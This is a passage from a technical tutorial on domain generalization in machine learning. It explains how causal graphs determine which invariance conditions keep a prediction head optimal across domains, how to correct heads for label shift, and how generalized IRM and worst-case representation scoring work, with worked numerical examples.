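Sufficiency keeps an unrestricted head optimal in every domain, and label-conditional invariance does so apart from the effect of changes in label frequencies. How the data arise determines which of these conditions a developer can obtain. Wang and Veitch derive the matching condition from a causal description of how domains differ.

### Domains that differ in a hidden cause

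A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Besides the input X, the label Y and the domain E, Wang and Veitch's graphs contain two kinds of hidden variable:

- Z stands for nuisance factors, such as the light in a clinic or the wear of its camera. Z affects X but does not cause Y.
- U is a common cause that links Z and Y. The wealth of a district, for example, could influence both how many patients have retinopathy and how good the clinic's camera is.

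The domain affects only how frequent each value of U is:

Pₑ(x, y, z) = Σ_u Pₑ(u) · P(x, y, z | u)

In every clinic, disease damages blood vessels the same way and a lamp brightens photographs the same way, but the correlation between brightness and illness changes with Pₑ(u). The two-bit example fits this description if colour is Z and U has four values, one for each combination of label and colour. Changing the frequencies of these four values can produce any β.

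Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined what it means for a predictor to ignore Z. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A representation φ is counterfactually invariant if φ(X(z)) = φ(X(z′)) with probability 1 for all values z and z′. In one of their examples, a model predicts a film's star rating from a review's text, and Z is the film's genre. Replacing a comedian's name with a romantic actor's should not change the prediction.

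Let V be the part of X that Z does not affect. A representation is counterfactually invariant exactly when it is a function of V, and Veitch and colleagues prove that such a V exists if Z is discrete. In the two-bit example, V is the shape bit. In a retinal photograph, V is something like the pattern of damaged vessels rather than a set of pixels.

The definition concerns Z, not E. A clinic with more ill patients will produce different values of φ(X), and a useful representation must allow this.

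### Three causal graphs

Wang and Veitch find three families of graph that fit their description. In all of them, U affects Z and Z affects X. They differ in how U, V and Y are connected.

| Graph | Connection | Example | Condition that follows | Head trained on φ(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | U → Y → V | disease and retinal image | φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | optimal up to label shift |
| Confounded-descendant | U → V → Y | medical tests | Y ⊥ E given φ(X) | optimal in every domain |
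| Confounded-outcome | U → Y ← V | helpfulness of reviews | φ(X) ⊥ E | no guarantee without further assumptions |

Behnam and Wang (2026) explain in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* why no other family is possible if the domain acts only through hidden common causes. A causal graph has no cycles, so either the label causes the features or the features cause the label. If the features cause the label, U influences the label either through the features or by another path.

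Diagnosing retinopathy is an anti-causal task because the disease changes the appearance of the retina. U can influence V only by changing Y. Among ill patients, the pattern of damaged vessels therefore has the same distribution in every clinic, and the same is true among healthy patients. This property, called label-conditional invariance, also holds for every function of V. U can still change the proportion of patients who are ill, so the head is optimal up to label shift, a change in label frequencies between domains.

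As an example of the confounded-descendant graph, suppose a hospital predicts strokes from a set of test readings. High blood pressure helps cause strokes, and the make of the measuring device (Z) affects the readings. A patient's region (U) influences both blood pressure and the make of the device, but it influences strokes only through blood pressure. Therefore, among patients with the same blood pressure, the probability of a stroke is the same in every region. This is sufficiency, so an unrestricted head trained on V is optimal in every region, even if strokes are much more common in some.

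Wang and Veitch prove sufficiency for the whole of V, but the result does not extend to every function of V. For example, a constant representation is counterfactually invariant but violates sufficiency whenever label frequencies change. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a less trivial example. The label depends on several binary inputs by the same rule in every domain, but φ(X) is only the sum of the inputs, so it merges input combinations that have different label probabilities.

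With two inputs, suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if only the first input equals 1, and with probability 0.3 if only the second does. If the first case makes up 80% of the inputs with sum 1 in the training domain, the label is 1 for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of them. If it makes up 20% in a new domain, the label is 1 for only 42%. The trained head still predicts 1, so it errs on 58% of these inputs, while the best head errs on 42%. A sum with randomly drawn weights would avoid the problem, because its value almost surely determines every input. The conclusion for the confounded-descendant graph therefore holds only if φ retains all the information V carries about Y. The conditions for the other two graphs hold for any function of V.

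### Why review helpfulness is the difficult case

In the confounded-outcome example, a model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful. The nuisance factor Z is the review's sentiment, and U is the type of product. For example, people who review books may be more upbeat, and people who buy books may be more willing to mark reviews as helpful. U does not influence V, so every function of V has the same distribution in every domain. This marginal invariance is not enough to keep a head optimal, because U still affects the label Y directly and the relation between φ(X) and Y can therefore change.

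Suppose half of all reviews are technical, whatever the product. For books, technical reviews are helpful 75% of the time and other reviews 25% of the time. For shoes, these rates are reversed. If books make up 90% of the training domain, 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of technical reviews there are helpful. If books make up only 10% of a new domain, 30% of its technical reviews are helpful. The head learns to predict "helpful" for technical reviews and "unhelpful" for others. In the new domain, it is wrong 70% of the time, while the opposite rule would be wrong 30% of the time. The head fails even though the representation is counterfactually invariant and half of all reviews are helpful in both domains.

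The failure requires an interaction, in which the effect of V on the label depends on U. Veitch and colleagues exclude this by assuming additive effects:

Y = g(V) + h(U) + noise

Because the noise has mean zero given V, and V and U are independent, the mean of Y given V in domain e is g(V) plus the average of h(U) in that domain. A change in U can therefore only shift all predictions by the same constant. Veitch and colleagues also assume that the distribution of Y stays the same, which fixes the constant. They further require that the rest of X adds no information about Y once V and Z are known, and that data collection did not select cases by Y and Z. Under these assumptions, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest squared error or cross-entropy in training also has the lowest among such predictors in the new domain.

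A developer can't tell from the distribution of φ(X) whether effects are additive, so they need some other reason to assume additivity. Counterfactual invariance can also exclude useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, which readers find more helpful in every domain. A counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore length because it depends on sentiment. For this reason, Veitch and colleagues find that such a predictor is not worst-case optimal in general.

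### The implication runs one way

The derivations show that counterfactual invariance implies a statistical condition. Developers usually rely on the converse, penalising violations of the condition in the hope that φ will stop depending on Z. This can fail. For example, the colour bit satisfies marginal invariance even though it consists only of Z.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions gives any lower bound on how often a binary output would stay the same if Z changed. For example, suppose Z is the light in a photograph and the representation is a single bit, which equals 1 in half of all bright photographs and half of all dark ones. Two mechanisms could produce the same data: the light may have no influence on the bit, or the bit may combine the light with a hidden fair coin so that changing the light would flip the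 bit in every photograph.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can only use inputs that Z does not affect. If Z affects every input, the function must be constant. This is discouraging for photographs, since light affects every pixel. However, "almost all" refers to all possible parameter values, and real data may have regularities that most of these models lack. In one of their examples, Z either adds 2 to a whole number X or leaves it alone, so whether X is even or odd doesn't depend on Z. Similarly, uniform brightening changes every pixel but can leave the outline of a vessel intact. They leave open which more general models allow such exceptions.

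The head transfers as long as the statistical condition holds in the new domain. Counterfactual invariance is valuable because it ensures that the condition holds for every possible Pₑ(u), subject to the qualification about retaining V in the confounded-descendant case.

### Enforcing the wrong condition

Veitch and colleagues tested what happens when the penalty does not match the causal graph. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on Amazon reviews, using the star rating as a measurable stand-in for sentiment. A marginal penalty discouraged any dependence between predictions and Z, while a label-conditional penalty discouraged it only among cases with the same label. The anti-causal task was to predict whether a product was tagged as clothing. When the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews, the label-conditional penalty, which matches the anti-causal graph,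 made predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while the marginal penalty made them more sensitive.

The two-bit example suggests a reason. In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so the mean of X1 is 0.35 when colour is +1 and −0.35 when colour is −1. A predictor that uses only shape is therefore correlated with colour, and a marginal penalty raises its loss. A linear predictor can remove the correlation by giving colour a negative weight, because X1 − 0.35·X2 has mean zero for either colour. Unlike the shape-only predictor, this one depends on Z.

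The mismatch did less damage in a synthetic anti-causal task, where the spelling of "the" and "a" encoded Z. Changing the spelling flipped 1.4% of predictions under the best label-conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best marginal one, although strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy. When the researchers changed the correlation between sentiment and the label in the Amazon data, the penalty that matched the graph gave the best results in both the anti-causal and the helpfulness tasks. All these experiments trained the whole model together, so they provide evidence about how to learn φ but don't test refitting a head on it.

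### Ideal data augmentation

Wang and Veitch identify data augmentation as one approach that yields counterfactual invariance under all three graphs. The developer makes altered copies of the training inputs and trains φ to give the same output for each original and its copies. If the copies show what the input would have been under other values of Z, this enforces the definition of counterfactual invariance directly, so the developer doesn't need to know which statistical condition follows from the graph. In the two-bit example, the developer only needs to copy each case with the colour flipped, because a representation with φ(X1, X2) = φ(X1, −X2) can depend only on shape.

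The alterations have to meet two requirements:

- They must leave V unchanged. If a developer imitates a poor camera by blurring photographs, for example, the blur may erase small haemorrhages, and φ then learns to ignore a sign of the disease.
- Together, they must cover all the ways in which Z can vary. If the developer changes only the brightness, φ can still pick up traces of a worn lens or an undilated pupil.

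Standard augmentations rarely meet both requirements, because nobody has a complete list of the nuisance factors or a way to simulate each one. The requirements are even harder to meet for text. Veitch and colleagues note that changing a document's sentiment automatically is difficult in general, and that their adjective swaps produce only a limited set of counterfactual pairs.

Even perfect augmentation solves only the first stage of the method. It makes φ a function of V, but under the confounded-outcome graph the relation between V and the label may change between domains. A head trained on perfectly augmented reviews would still fail in the example with books and shoes.

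### When ordinary training is enough

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, classify graphs by whether ERM already finds a predictor that works in every domain. They assume that X combines stable and unstable features without losing either:

- In their causal graph, stable features cause the label and the label causes the unstable features. Vaccination rates affect the spread of a disease, for example, and the disease makes people cough. How much people cough also depends on the season.
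- In their anti-causal graph, the label causes both kinds of feature.
- In their "fully informative" graph, stable features cause both the label and the unstable features. The severity of an illness affects whether a patient returns to hospital and how long the first stay lasts, but the length of the stay does not itself cause the return.

In the fully informative graph, which is the easy case, the unstable features add no information about the label once the stable features are known, so with unlimited data ERM gains no accuracy from using them. The two-bit example would become easy if colour were a noisy copy of shape rather than of the label, because the best prediction from both bits would then be 0.5·X1 at any noise level. In the causal and anti-causal graphs, the unstable features carry extra information about the label, and ERM uses it.

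The same reasoning applies to part of Wang and Veitch's classification. Under the confounded-descendant graph, if Y has no effect on X, the features that Z affects add nothing once V is known. An unrestricted head on all of X is then also optimal in every domain where the training data cover the inputs. A frozen invariant representation can still help with limited data or a restricted head, but it has no advantage in the ideal case. The two papers differ on the anti-causal graph because Salaudeen and Koyejo assume that label frequencies stay the same, while Wang and Veitch allow them to shift.

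In both hard graphs, stable and unstable features are independent given the label within each domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo use this property to learn two representations, penalising dependence between them given the label. In a simulation of the causal graph, ERM gave the stable input a weight of 0.29 and the unstable one 0.71, and IRM's weights were almost identical. Salaudeen and Koyejo's method gave 1.01 and 0.06, close to the ideal weights of 1.04 and 0.

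Their results on real data fit the classification less neatly. They treat Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, as an easy case, but ERM averaged 44.2% accuracy on unseen locations, compared with 49.2% for their method. This doesn't refute the theory, which concerns unlimited data, but evidently ERM isn't always the best choice in practice for a dataset classed as easy.

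### When the graph is unknown

The main objection to this approach is that developers rarely know the causal graph. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, adding that the training domains usually do not reveal which features are invariant and that ERM frequently outperforms causal methods on realistic benchmarks. Even a known graph may not be enough. In their example, a developer predicting skin cancer in a new population knows its causes and symptoms, but not whether one of the symptoms appears in the same way there. Using only the causes is safe, while including the symptom gives better predictions if it is stable and misleading ones if it is not.

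Researchers disagree about the causal structure of Colored MNIST, even though its construction is fully documented. Salaudeen and Koyejo classify it as causal, and Behnam and Wang as anti-causal. The causal description follows the construction more closely, because the digit determines the label, apart from random errors, and the label then determines the colour. The disagreement doesn't matter for the head in the two-bit version, because shape satisfies all the invariance conditions at once. For the same reason, testing these conditions on shape cannot identify the causal graph.

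Behnam and Wang try to infer the graph from the data. Their method measures how strongly a representation violates each of the three conditions and gives more weight to the conditions it violates less. On synthetic data, the method identified the correct graph at least 89% of the time with 2,000 cases and at least 95% with 5,000. On five tasks built from published causal networks, it was correct in 75% to 95% of runs.

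The results on images are weaker. On Colored MNIST, the method had an accuracy of 45.2% in the test domain, compared with 27.2% for ERM. This is worse than guessing between the two labels, even though the researchers chose the penalty strength using accuracy in the test domain. They say IRM scored lower, at 21.3%, because it enforces the wrong condition. However, the standard deviations for ERM and IRM both exceed 11 percentage points, and a method that enforced the supposedly correct condition reached only 10.3%.

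PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, gives direct evidence that real shifts may fit none of the three graphs. Behnam and Wang trained on three styles at a time and rejected all three conditions at the 5% level each time. The closest graph was confounded-descendant when they held out photographs or cartoons, and anti-causal when they held out paintings or sketches. They therefore describe each result as the nearest match for that training set, not as an identified causal structure.

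Jalaldoust and Bareinboim replace knowledge of the graph with two general assumptions. The first is that any mechanism that stayed the same across the training domains will also stay the same in the new domain. Suppose a developer has photographs of a room from spring and summer and wants to make predictions in the fall. If people decided when to switch on the light in the same way in both seasons, the developer assumes they will decide the same way in the fall. The second assumption is that no invariance in the training data is a coincidence. Under these assumptions, the training data determine the mean of Y given φ(X) in the new domain if and only if this mean is the same in all training domains. The developer can test whether the mean is the same in all training domains, but can't test the two assumptions.

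They also show that a developer who knows the causal graph can sometimes combine parts of the distribution from different training domains, even for a representation that is not invariant. In their simulation with four inputs, a classifier built this way outperformed both ERM and the best invariant representation once the samples were large enough.

Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it assumes restrictive causal structures. If V and Z have a common cause, their penalties discard more information than necessary. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that no invariance method consistently improves performance on benchmarks of real domain shifts. Their results also require that domains differ only in the distribution of U. A clinic that diagnoses retinopathy by a stricter standard falls outside all three graphs, because it can label the same retina differently from other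 clinics.

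## When label frequencies differ between domains

Label-conditional invariance is possible in anti-causal tasks such as screening for retinopathy. When it holds, a trained head can stop being optimal only if the label frequencies change. If the developer knows or can estimate the frequencies at a new clinic, a short formula gives the best head for that clinic without new labels.

### How the risk changes

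The risk of a head w in a new domain e′ is an average over labels:

Rₑ′(w∘φ) = Σ_y Pₑ′(y) · 𝔼[ℓ(w(φ(X)), y) | Y = y]

The expectation has no domain subscript because label-conditional invariance makes it the same everywhere. Multiplying and dividing each term by Pₑ(y) gives Wang and Veitch's formula, an average over the training domain e:

Rₑ′(w∘φ) = 𝔼ₑ[ (Pₑ′(Y) / Pₑ(Y)) · ℓ(w(φ(X)), Y) ]

It holds for any head and any loss, provided that every label in the new domain also occurs in the training domain. If the loss is never negative, the risk in the new domain is at most the training risk times the largest ratio Pₑ′(y)/Pₑ(y).

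Applying the formula to both the trained head and the best head for e′ also shows that the trained head's risk in e′ is at most the lowest risk possible on φ, multiplied by the largest ratio and divided by the smallest. If the share of ill patients falls from 50% to 45%, the ratios are 0.9 and 1.1, so the head's risk is at most 1.22 times the lowest possible. If the share falls to 10%, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.8, and the factor rises to 9, which makes the bound very weak.

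### Bounded risk is not optimality

In the two-bit example with φ(X) = X1, a head trained on balanced labels follows the shape bit and assigns a probability of 0.75 to the label that matches it. In the new domain, only 10% of labels are +1, but the shape bit still matches the label in 75% of cases for each label. The head's error therefore stays at 25%, below the bound of 1.8 × 25% = 45%.

However, a head that always predicts −1 is right 90% of the time. When X1 = +1, the label is +1 in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5% of all cases and −1 in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%, so −1 is three times as likely even though the shape indicates +1. The trained head's risk has not changed, but its excess risk is 15 percentage points.

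With 0-1 loss, the trained head remains optimal on φ until one label's frequency drops below 25%, because observing a shape multiplies the odds of its label by only 3. Cross-entropy also depends on the predicted probabilities, so any change in label frequencies makes the trained head suboptimal. In the domain with 10% positive labels, the trained head's cross-entropy is 0.562, compared with 0.277 for the best head on X1.

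### Correcting the head

The odds of the label +1 at a given value of φ(X) are a fixed likelihood ratio times the odds of the label in the domain, so only the second factor needs replacing. On the logarithmic scale, this is an addition. If π is the frequency of the label +1 in training and π′ is its frequency in the new domain, then

new log-odds = head's log-odds − log(π/(1−π)) + log(π′/(1−π′))

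For X1 = +1, the trained head's log-odds are log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The log prior odds were 0 in training and are log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 in the new domain, so the corrected log-odds are −1.10. This corresponds to a probability of 0.25, which matches the direct count. For X1 = −1, the corrected log-odds are −3.30, or a probability of 0.036. The corrected head predicts −1 in both cases, but its probabilities still separate a moderate risk from a low one.

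With more than two labels, the developer multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the products to sum to 1. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) derives the equivalent rule for densities with a Bayesian linear head on a frozen network.

The correction requires accurate probabilities, not just accurate classifications. If the head were overconfident and output 0.95 for X1 = +1, the correction would lower this to only 0.68, and the head would still predict +1. The developer should therefore calibrate the head on training-domain data before applying the correction.

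Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, applied this formula to models that predict whether an infection will resist an antibiotic. They trained the models on three US hospital systems, calibrated them and tested them on a fourth, using each system in turn as the test site. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In five of the 20 combinations of model and site, the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points. The correction improved four of these five and reduced their average error from 0.061 to 0.037. When the researchers resampled the data to a resistance rate of 40%, the correction reduced the median error from 0.20 to 0.06. These models were decision-tree ensembles on medical records rather than heads on frozen features, and the correction used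 the test site's true resistance rate, which a hospital would have to estimate.

The same formula can remove an unstable feature from a head that already uses it. In the two-bit example, the ERM head on both bits adds 1.10 to the log-odds when shape is +1 and subtracts 1.10 when it is −1. It does the same for colour, with 1.73. The label is +1 in 85% of training cases with colour +1 and 15% of those with colour −1, and the colour term is the log of these prior odds. Correcting the label frequency to 50% in both colour groups removes this term and leaves the shape-only predictor.

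In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) applied this idea to chest X-rays, where a drain often accompanies a collapsed lung because drains are used to treat it. They recalibrated the classifier separately for images with and without a drain. For a fine-tuned network, this raised the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where the drain was misleading. It lowered the AUROC from nearly 1 to 0.73 on images where the drain pointed to the right answer. Recalibration also improved heads on frozen medical image encoders. The method requires knowing whether each new image contains a drain.

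### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

A clinic rarely knows its label frequencies in advance, but the head's own predictions contain information about them. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from the fact that, under label shift, a fixed classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate in both domains. If ŷ is its prediction, then

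Pₑ′(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ | y) · Pₑ′(y)

The developer measures P(ŷ | y) on labelled training-domain data held out from fitting, counts how often each label is predicted in the new domain, and solves the linear equations for Pₑ′(y). In the two-bit example, the head predicts +1 for 75% of positive cases, 25% of negative cases, and 30% of all cases in the new domain. So 0.75π′ + 0.25(1 − π′) = 0.30, which gives a positive share of π′ = 0.1. Counting the positive predictions alone would have given 0.30, three times the correct share.

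The method requires every label in the new domain to occur in training, and the matrix of prediction rates to be invertible. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, but a weak one makes the estimate noisy. In this example, solving for π′ doubles any error in the measured 30%. With 1,000 unlabelled cases and known error rates, the standard error of π′ is about 3 percentage points. If shape were wrong 45% of the time instead of 25%, solving for π′ would multiply the error by 10. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth as both samples grow. Their error bound worsens when the classifier can hardly distinguish some labels.

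The expectation-maximisation algorithm of Saerens and colleagues also estimates the label frequencies. It repeatedly corrects the head's probabilities using the current estimate of the frequencies, then takes the average corrected probability as the new estimate. In the two-bit example, the estimate starts at 50% and falls to 40%, 33%, 28% and so on down to 10%. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends this algorithm to general label spaces.

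Lipton and colleagues assume that the whole input X has the same distribution given Y, which fails whenever the lighting or camera changes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that the equations also hold under label-conditional invariance of φ(X), which they call generalized label shift. The rest of the input can change because the prediction depends on X only through φ(X).

### What the guarantees cover

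Tachet des Combes and colleagues also bound the difference between a classifier's error rates in the two domains. Under generalized label shift, this difference is at most the sum of the absolute differences in label frequencies, multiplied by the largest error rate for any one label. For the shape-only head, this is (0.4 + 0.4) × 0.25 = 0.20, so the new error is at most 45%, the same limit that the largest ratio gives. Their bound on the sum of the two errors is tighter here. The sum is at most 50%, so the new error is at most 25%, which equals the actual error.

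Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that if the label frequencies differ between two domains, no representation can give φ(X) and Y the same joint distribution in both. This follows almost immediately, because the joint distribution determines the label frequencies. Under label-conditional invariance, however, weighting the training cases by Pₑ′(y)/Pₑ(y) makes the joint distributions equal. Any head then has the same risk on the weighted training data as in the new domain, so the same head is best for both.

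Luo and Ren's bound also allows for imperfect weights and imperfect invariance. If the loss never exceeds M, the weighted training risk differs from the risk in the new domain by at most 2M times the sum of two distances. The first, between the weighted and the true label frequencies, shrinks as the weights improve. The second is the average distance between the two domains' distributions of φ(X) given the label, and better weights do not reduce it.

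### When the representation shifts as well

Imperfect invariance can make the estimated label frequency badly wrong. Suppose a developer freezes the colour bit instead of shape and trains on the pooled data with balanced labels, where colour is wrong 15% of the time. In the new domain, colour is wrong 90% of the time (β = 0.9) and 10% of labels are +1, so the colour bit is +1 in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of cases. The equations then estimate the frequency of +1 labels as (0.82 − 0.15)/0.70 = 96%, when the true frequency is 10%.

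The developer cannot detect the mistake from the unlabelled data, because reweighting the training data to 96% positive labels gives colour exactly the same distribution as in the new domain. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) raises the related concern that the data may not identify both the representation and the label weights when a method learns them together.

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, found that estimating and correcting label frequencies can make predictions worse on real frozen features. They trained linear heads on 15 frozen image encoders to classify white blood cells, then tested them on three datasets from other sources, each with six different mixes of cell types. The method of Lipton and colleagues lowered the average score in all 18 settings, by 0.035 on a scale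 from 0 to 1. Sharma and Tapadiva attribute this to changes in the features between scanners, which correcting label frequencies cannot undo. Rescaling the features, with equal weight for each predicted cell type, raised the average score in all 18 settings, by 0.059. Combining the rescaling with the frequency correction gave about the same result.

Experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues also suggest that correcting the head cannot repair a poor representation. In one digit task, they made half of the classes rarer in the source. DANN, which relies on marginal matching, reached 83.2% accuracy. Using the true label weights only in the classification loss gave 84.5%, while using them only in the matching loss gave 94.4%. They trained the representation and the head together, so this is indirect evidence about freezing. Still, if φ was learned by marginal matching, correcting the head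 afterward is probably too late.

A simple correction did better on a broader range of data. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target datasets, where label frequencies changed and the distribution of inputs given the label also changed to some extent. When label frequencies changed a lot, popular methods often did worse than a classifier trained only on the source. The researchers balanced the classes during training, using predicted labels for the target, and then corrected the classifier with estimated target frequencies. This often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, and lowered it by less than half a point when the frequencies had not changed. One of the weighted methods of Tachet des Combes and colleagues often failed to beat the source-only classifier.

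### A version of IRM for label shift

Differences in label frequencies between training domains also cause problems in the first stage. When these frequencies differ in an anti-causal task, ordinary IRM usually has no solution. Even a constant representation fails IRM's test, because the best constant prediction depends on how common each label is in the domain.

Wang and Veitch therefore define generalized IRM (gIRM), which evaluates every domain as if its labels had the same reference distribution P₀. A representation φ satisfies gIRM if a single head w minimises

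𝔼ₑ[ (P₀(Y) / Pₑ(Y)) · ℓ(w(φ(X)), Y) ]

in every domain e. This is the reweighted risk from above, with P₀ in place of the new domain's label frequencies. If φ satisfies label-conditional invariance, the expression has the same value in every domain for any given head, so the best head is also the same.

This proves one half of their Theorem 13: in an anti-causal task, every representation with label-conditional invariance satisfies gIRM, whatever P₀ is. The other half states that in a confounded-descendant task, where the features cause the label, every representation with sufficiency satisfies ordinary IRM. The theorem doesn't include the converse in either case, so a representation can satisfy IRM or gIRM without satisfying the corresponding stronger condition.

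A head trained under gIRM is optimal for the label frequencies P₀. If the frequencies in the new domain differ from P₀, the developer still has to add the change in log prior odds.

### Two experiments with the two-bit example

Wang and Veitch tested both versions of IRM on two variants of the two-bit example. Shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in both variants. There are four training domains with the following settings:

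| Domain | β: colour disagrees with label | γ: probability of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Training 2 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Training 3 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Training 4 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Test | 0.90 | 0.5 |

In the anti-causal variant, γ is the probability that the label is −1, and the label determines both bits, apart from random errors. In the confounded-descendant variant, γ is the probability that the shape bit is −1. Shape determines the label, and the label determines the colour, again with random errors. Label frequencies differ between the training domains in both variants, but for different reasons.

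The researchers used IRMv1 and the corresponding version of gIRM, with values of α at which IRMv1 has no other known failure. The table gives the log-odds that predictors trained with cross-entropy loss assign to the label +1. The ideal output is 1.10 when X1 = +1 and −1.10 when X1 = −1, whatever the colour.

| X1 | X2 | Anti-causal: IRMv1 | Anti-causal: gIRMv1 | Confounded-descendant: IRMv1 | Confounded-descendant: gIRMv1 |
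|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

In the anti-causal variant, IRMv1 still uses colour: when X1 = +1, changing the colour flips its prediction. Its outputs imply an accuracy of 42.5% in the test domain, better than ERM's 10% but far below the 75% that shape alone achieves. The gIRMv1 predictor almost ignores colour and reaches 75%. When labels are balanced in every domain, as in the original two-bit example, IRM and gIRM accept the same representations.

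In the confounded-descendant variant, IRMv1 finds the ideal predictor, while gIRMv1 outputs 0 for every input and does no better than guessing. The cause is the reweighting by label. Before it, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, at either value of X1. The next table shows what happens when the weights make both labels equally common:

| Training domain | Share of +1 labels before balancing | Shape agrees with label after balancing | P(Y = +1 given X1 = +1) after balancing |
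|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60.7% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 70% | 60.7% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 40% | 71.9% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 60% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

In domain 1, for example, X1 is +1 in only 10% of cases, so the label is +1 in 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of cases. Balancing gives each case with a positive label a weight of 0.5/0.3 and each case with a negative label a weight of 0.5/0.7. Among cases with X1 = +1, this raises the share of positive labels from 75% to 87.5%. In domain 2, it lowers the share to 56.3%. Reweighting has made a stable feature unstable, and gIRM now accepts only a constant predictor.

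### Label balancing is a causal assumption

Developers often balance labels to make training easier. Wang and Veitch note that IRM implementations do this routinely, often without documenting it, and argue that it changes the assumed causal structure. Balancing preserves the distribution of the features given the label, so it is appropriate if the label causes the features. If the features cause the label, balancing can distort the relationship that the head needs to learn.

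The caution also applies to the second stage. Suppose a developer freezes the shape bit from the confounded-descendant variant and fits a head to data from domain 1 alone, after balancing the labels. For X1 = −1, the head assigns the label +1 a probability of 43.8%, although the true value is 25% in every domain. Applying the prior correction in a new domain because its label frequencies had changed would cause a similar error, since the uncorrected head was already optimal there.

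The training domains can help to distinguish the two cases if their label frequencies differ. In the anti-causal variant, 25% of examples with X1 = +1 have the label +1 in domain 1, compared with 96% in domain 2. In the confounded-descendant variant, the figure is 75% in both domains. A developer can make the same comparison for a frozen φ before deciding whether to balance.

Whether balancing more than the labels helps also depends on the causal graph. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) study joint balancing, which reweights the data so that the label and a known nuisance factor become independent. In an anti-causal task with handwritten digits, where coloured noise was the nuisance factor, joint balancing raised accuracy from 71.7% to 88.0% on data without the spurious correlation. It stopped working when they added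 a second nuisance factor that they did not balance, or when the noise colour depended on the label and the nuisance factor together. In a causal task, predicting the helpfulness of reviews, joint balancing made performance more stable, but the model was not optimal. For that task, they recommend a penalty that matches the causal graph, without balancing the data first.

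## Why the training domains must cover the representation

Sufficiency makes one unrestricted head optimal in every domain, but only at values of φ(X) that occur in training. The head's output at any other value doesn't affect the training risk, so training leaves it arbitrary, and the head can fail there even if the representation is perfectly invariant.

Take the shape bit from the two-bit example, leave out colour, and suppose that each clinic's camera prints a stamp S on its photographs. The stamp is 0 in clinic A and 1 in clinic B. The representation keeps both, φ(X) = (X1, S). Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time whatever the stamp, so sufficiency holds. A head trained in clinic A learns to follow the shape when S = 0, but it never encounters S = 1. All of these heads therefore have the lowest possible risk in A:

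| Output when S = 1 | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the shape | 25% | 25% |
| Always +1 | 25% | 50% |
| Always −1 | 25% | 50% |
| Opposite of the shape | 25% | 75% |

If φ dropped the stamp, every head with the lowest risk in A would also have an error of 25% in B. The problem is that, with the stamp, the supports of φ(X) in A and B have no value in common. The support in a domain is the set of values that occur there with positive probability.

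### A worst-case test of the representation

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, describe a game that penalises this kind of freedom. One person chooses φ and freezes it. Another receives a single source domain s and picks any head that minimises the risk there. The score of φ is the risk of the worst such choice in a target domain t, averaged over pairs of domains:

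Score(φ) = 𝔼₍ₛ,ₜ₎ [ max over w in Wₛ of Rₜ(w∘φ) ]

Wₛ is the set of heads with the lowest risk on φ in domain s, and every ordered pair of domains has positive probability. The head can be any function, all variables are discrete, and the second person knows the source risk exactly, so there is no sampling error. In the example with the stamp, if all four ordered pairs of clinics are equally likely, φ(X) = (X1, S) has a risk of 25% when source and target are the same and 75% when they differ. Its average risk is therefore 50%, compared with 25% for shape alone.

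Ruan and colleagues make two main assumptions:

- One full-input optimum f* is valid in all domains. At every input x that occurs in a domain, f*(x) is the unique best prediction there. As with risk-minimiser invariance, what must stay the same depends on the loss: the whole distribution of Y given x for cross-entropy, but only the most likely label for 0-1 loss.
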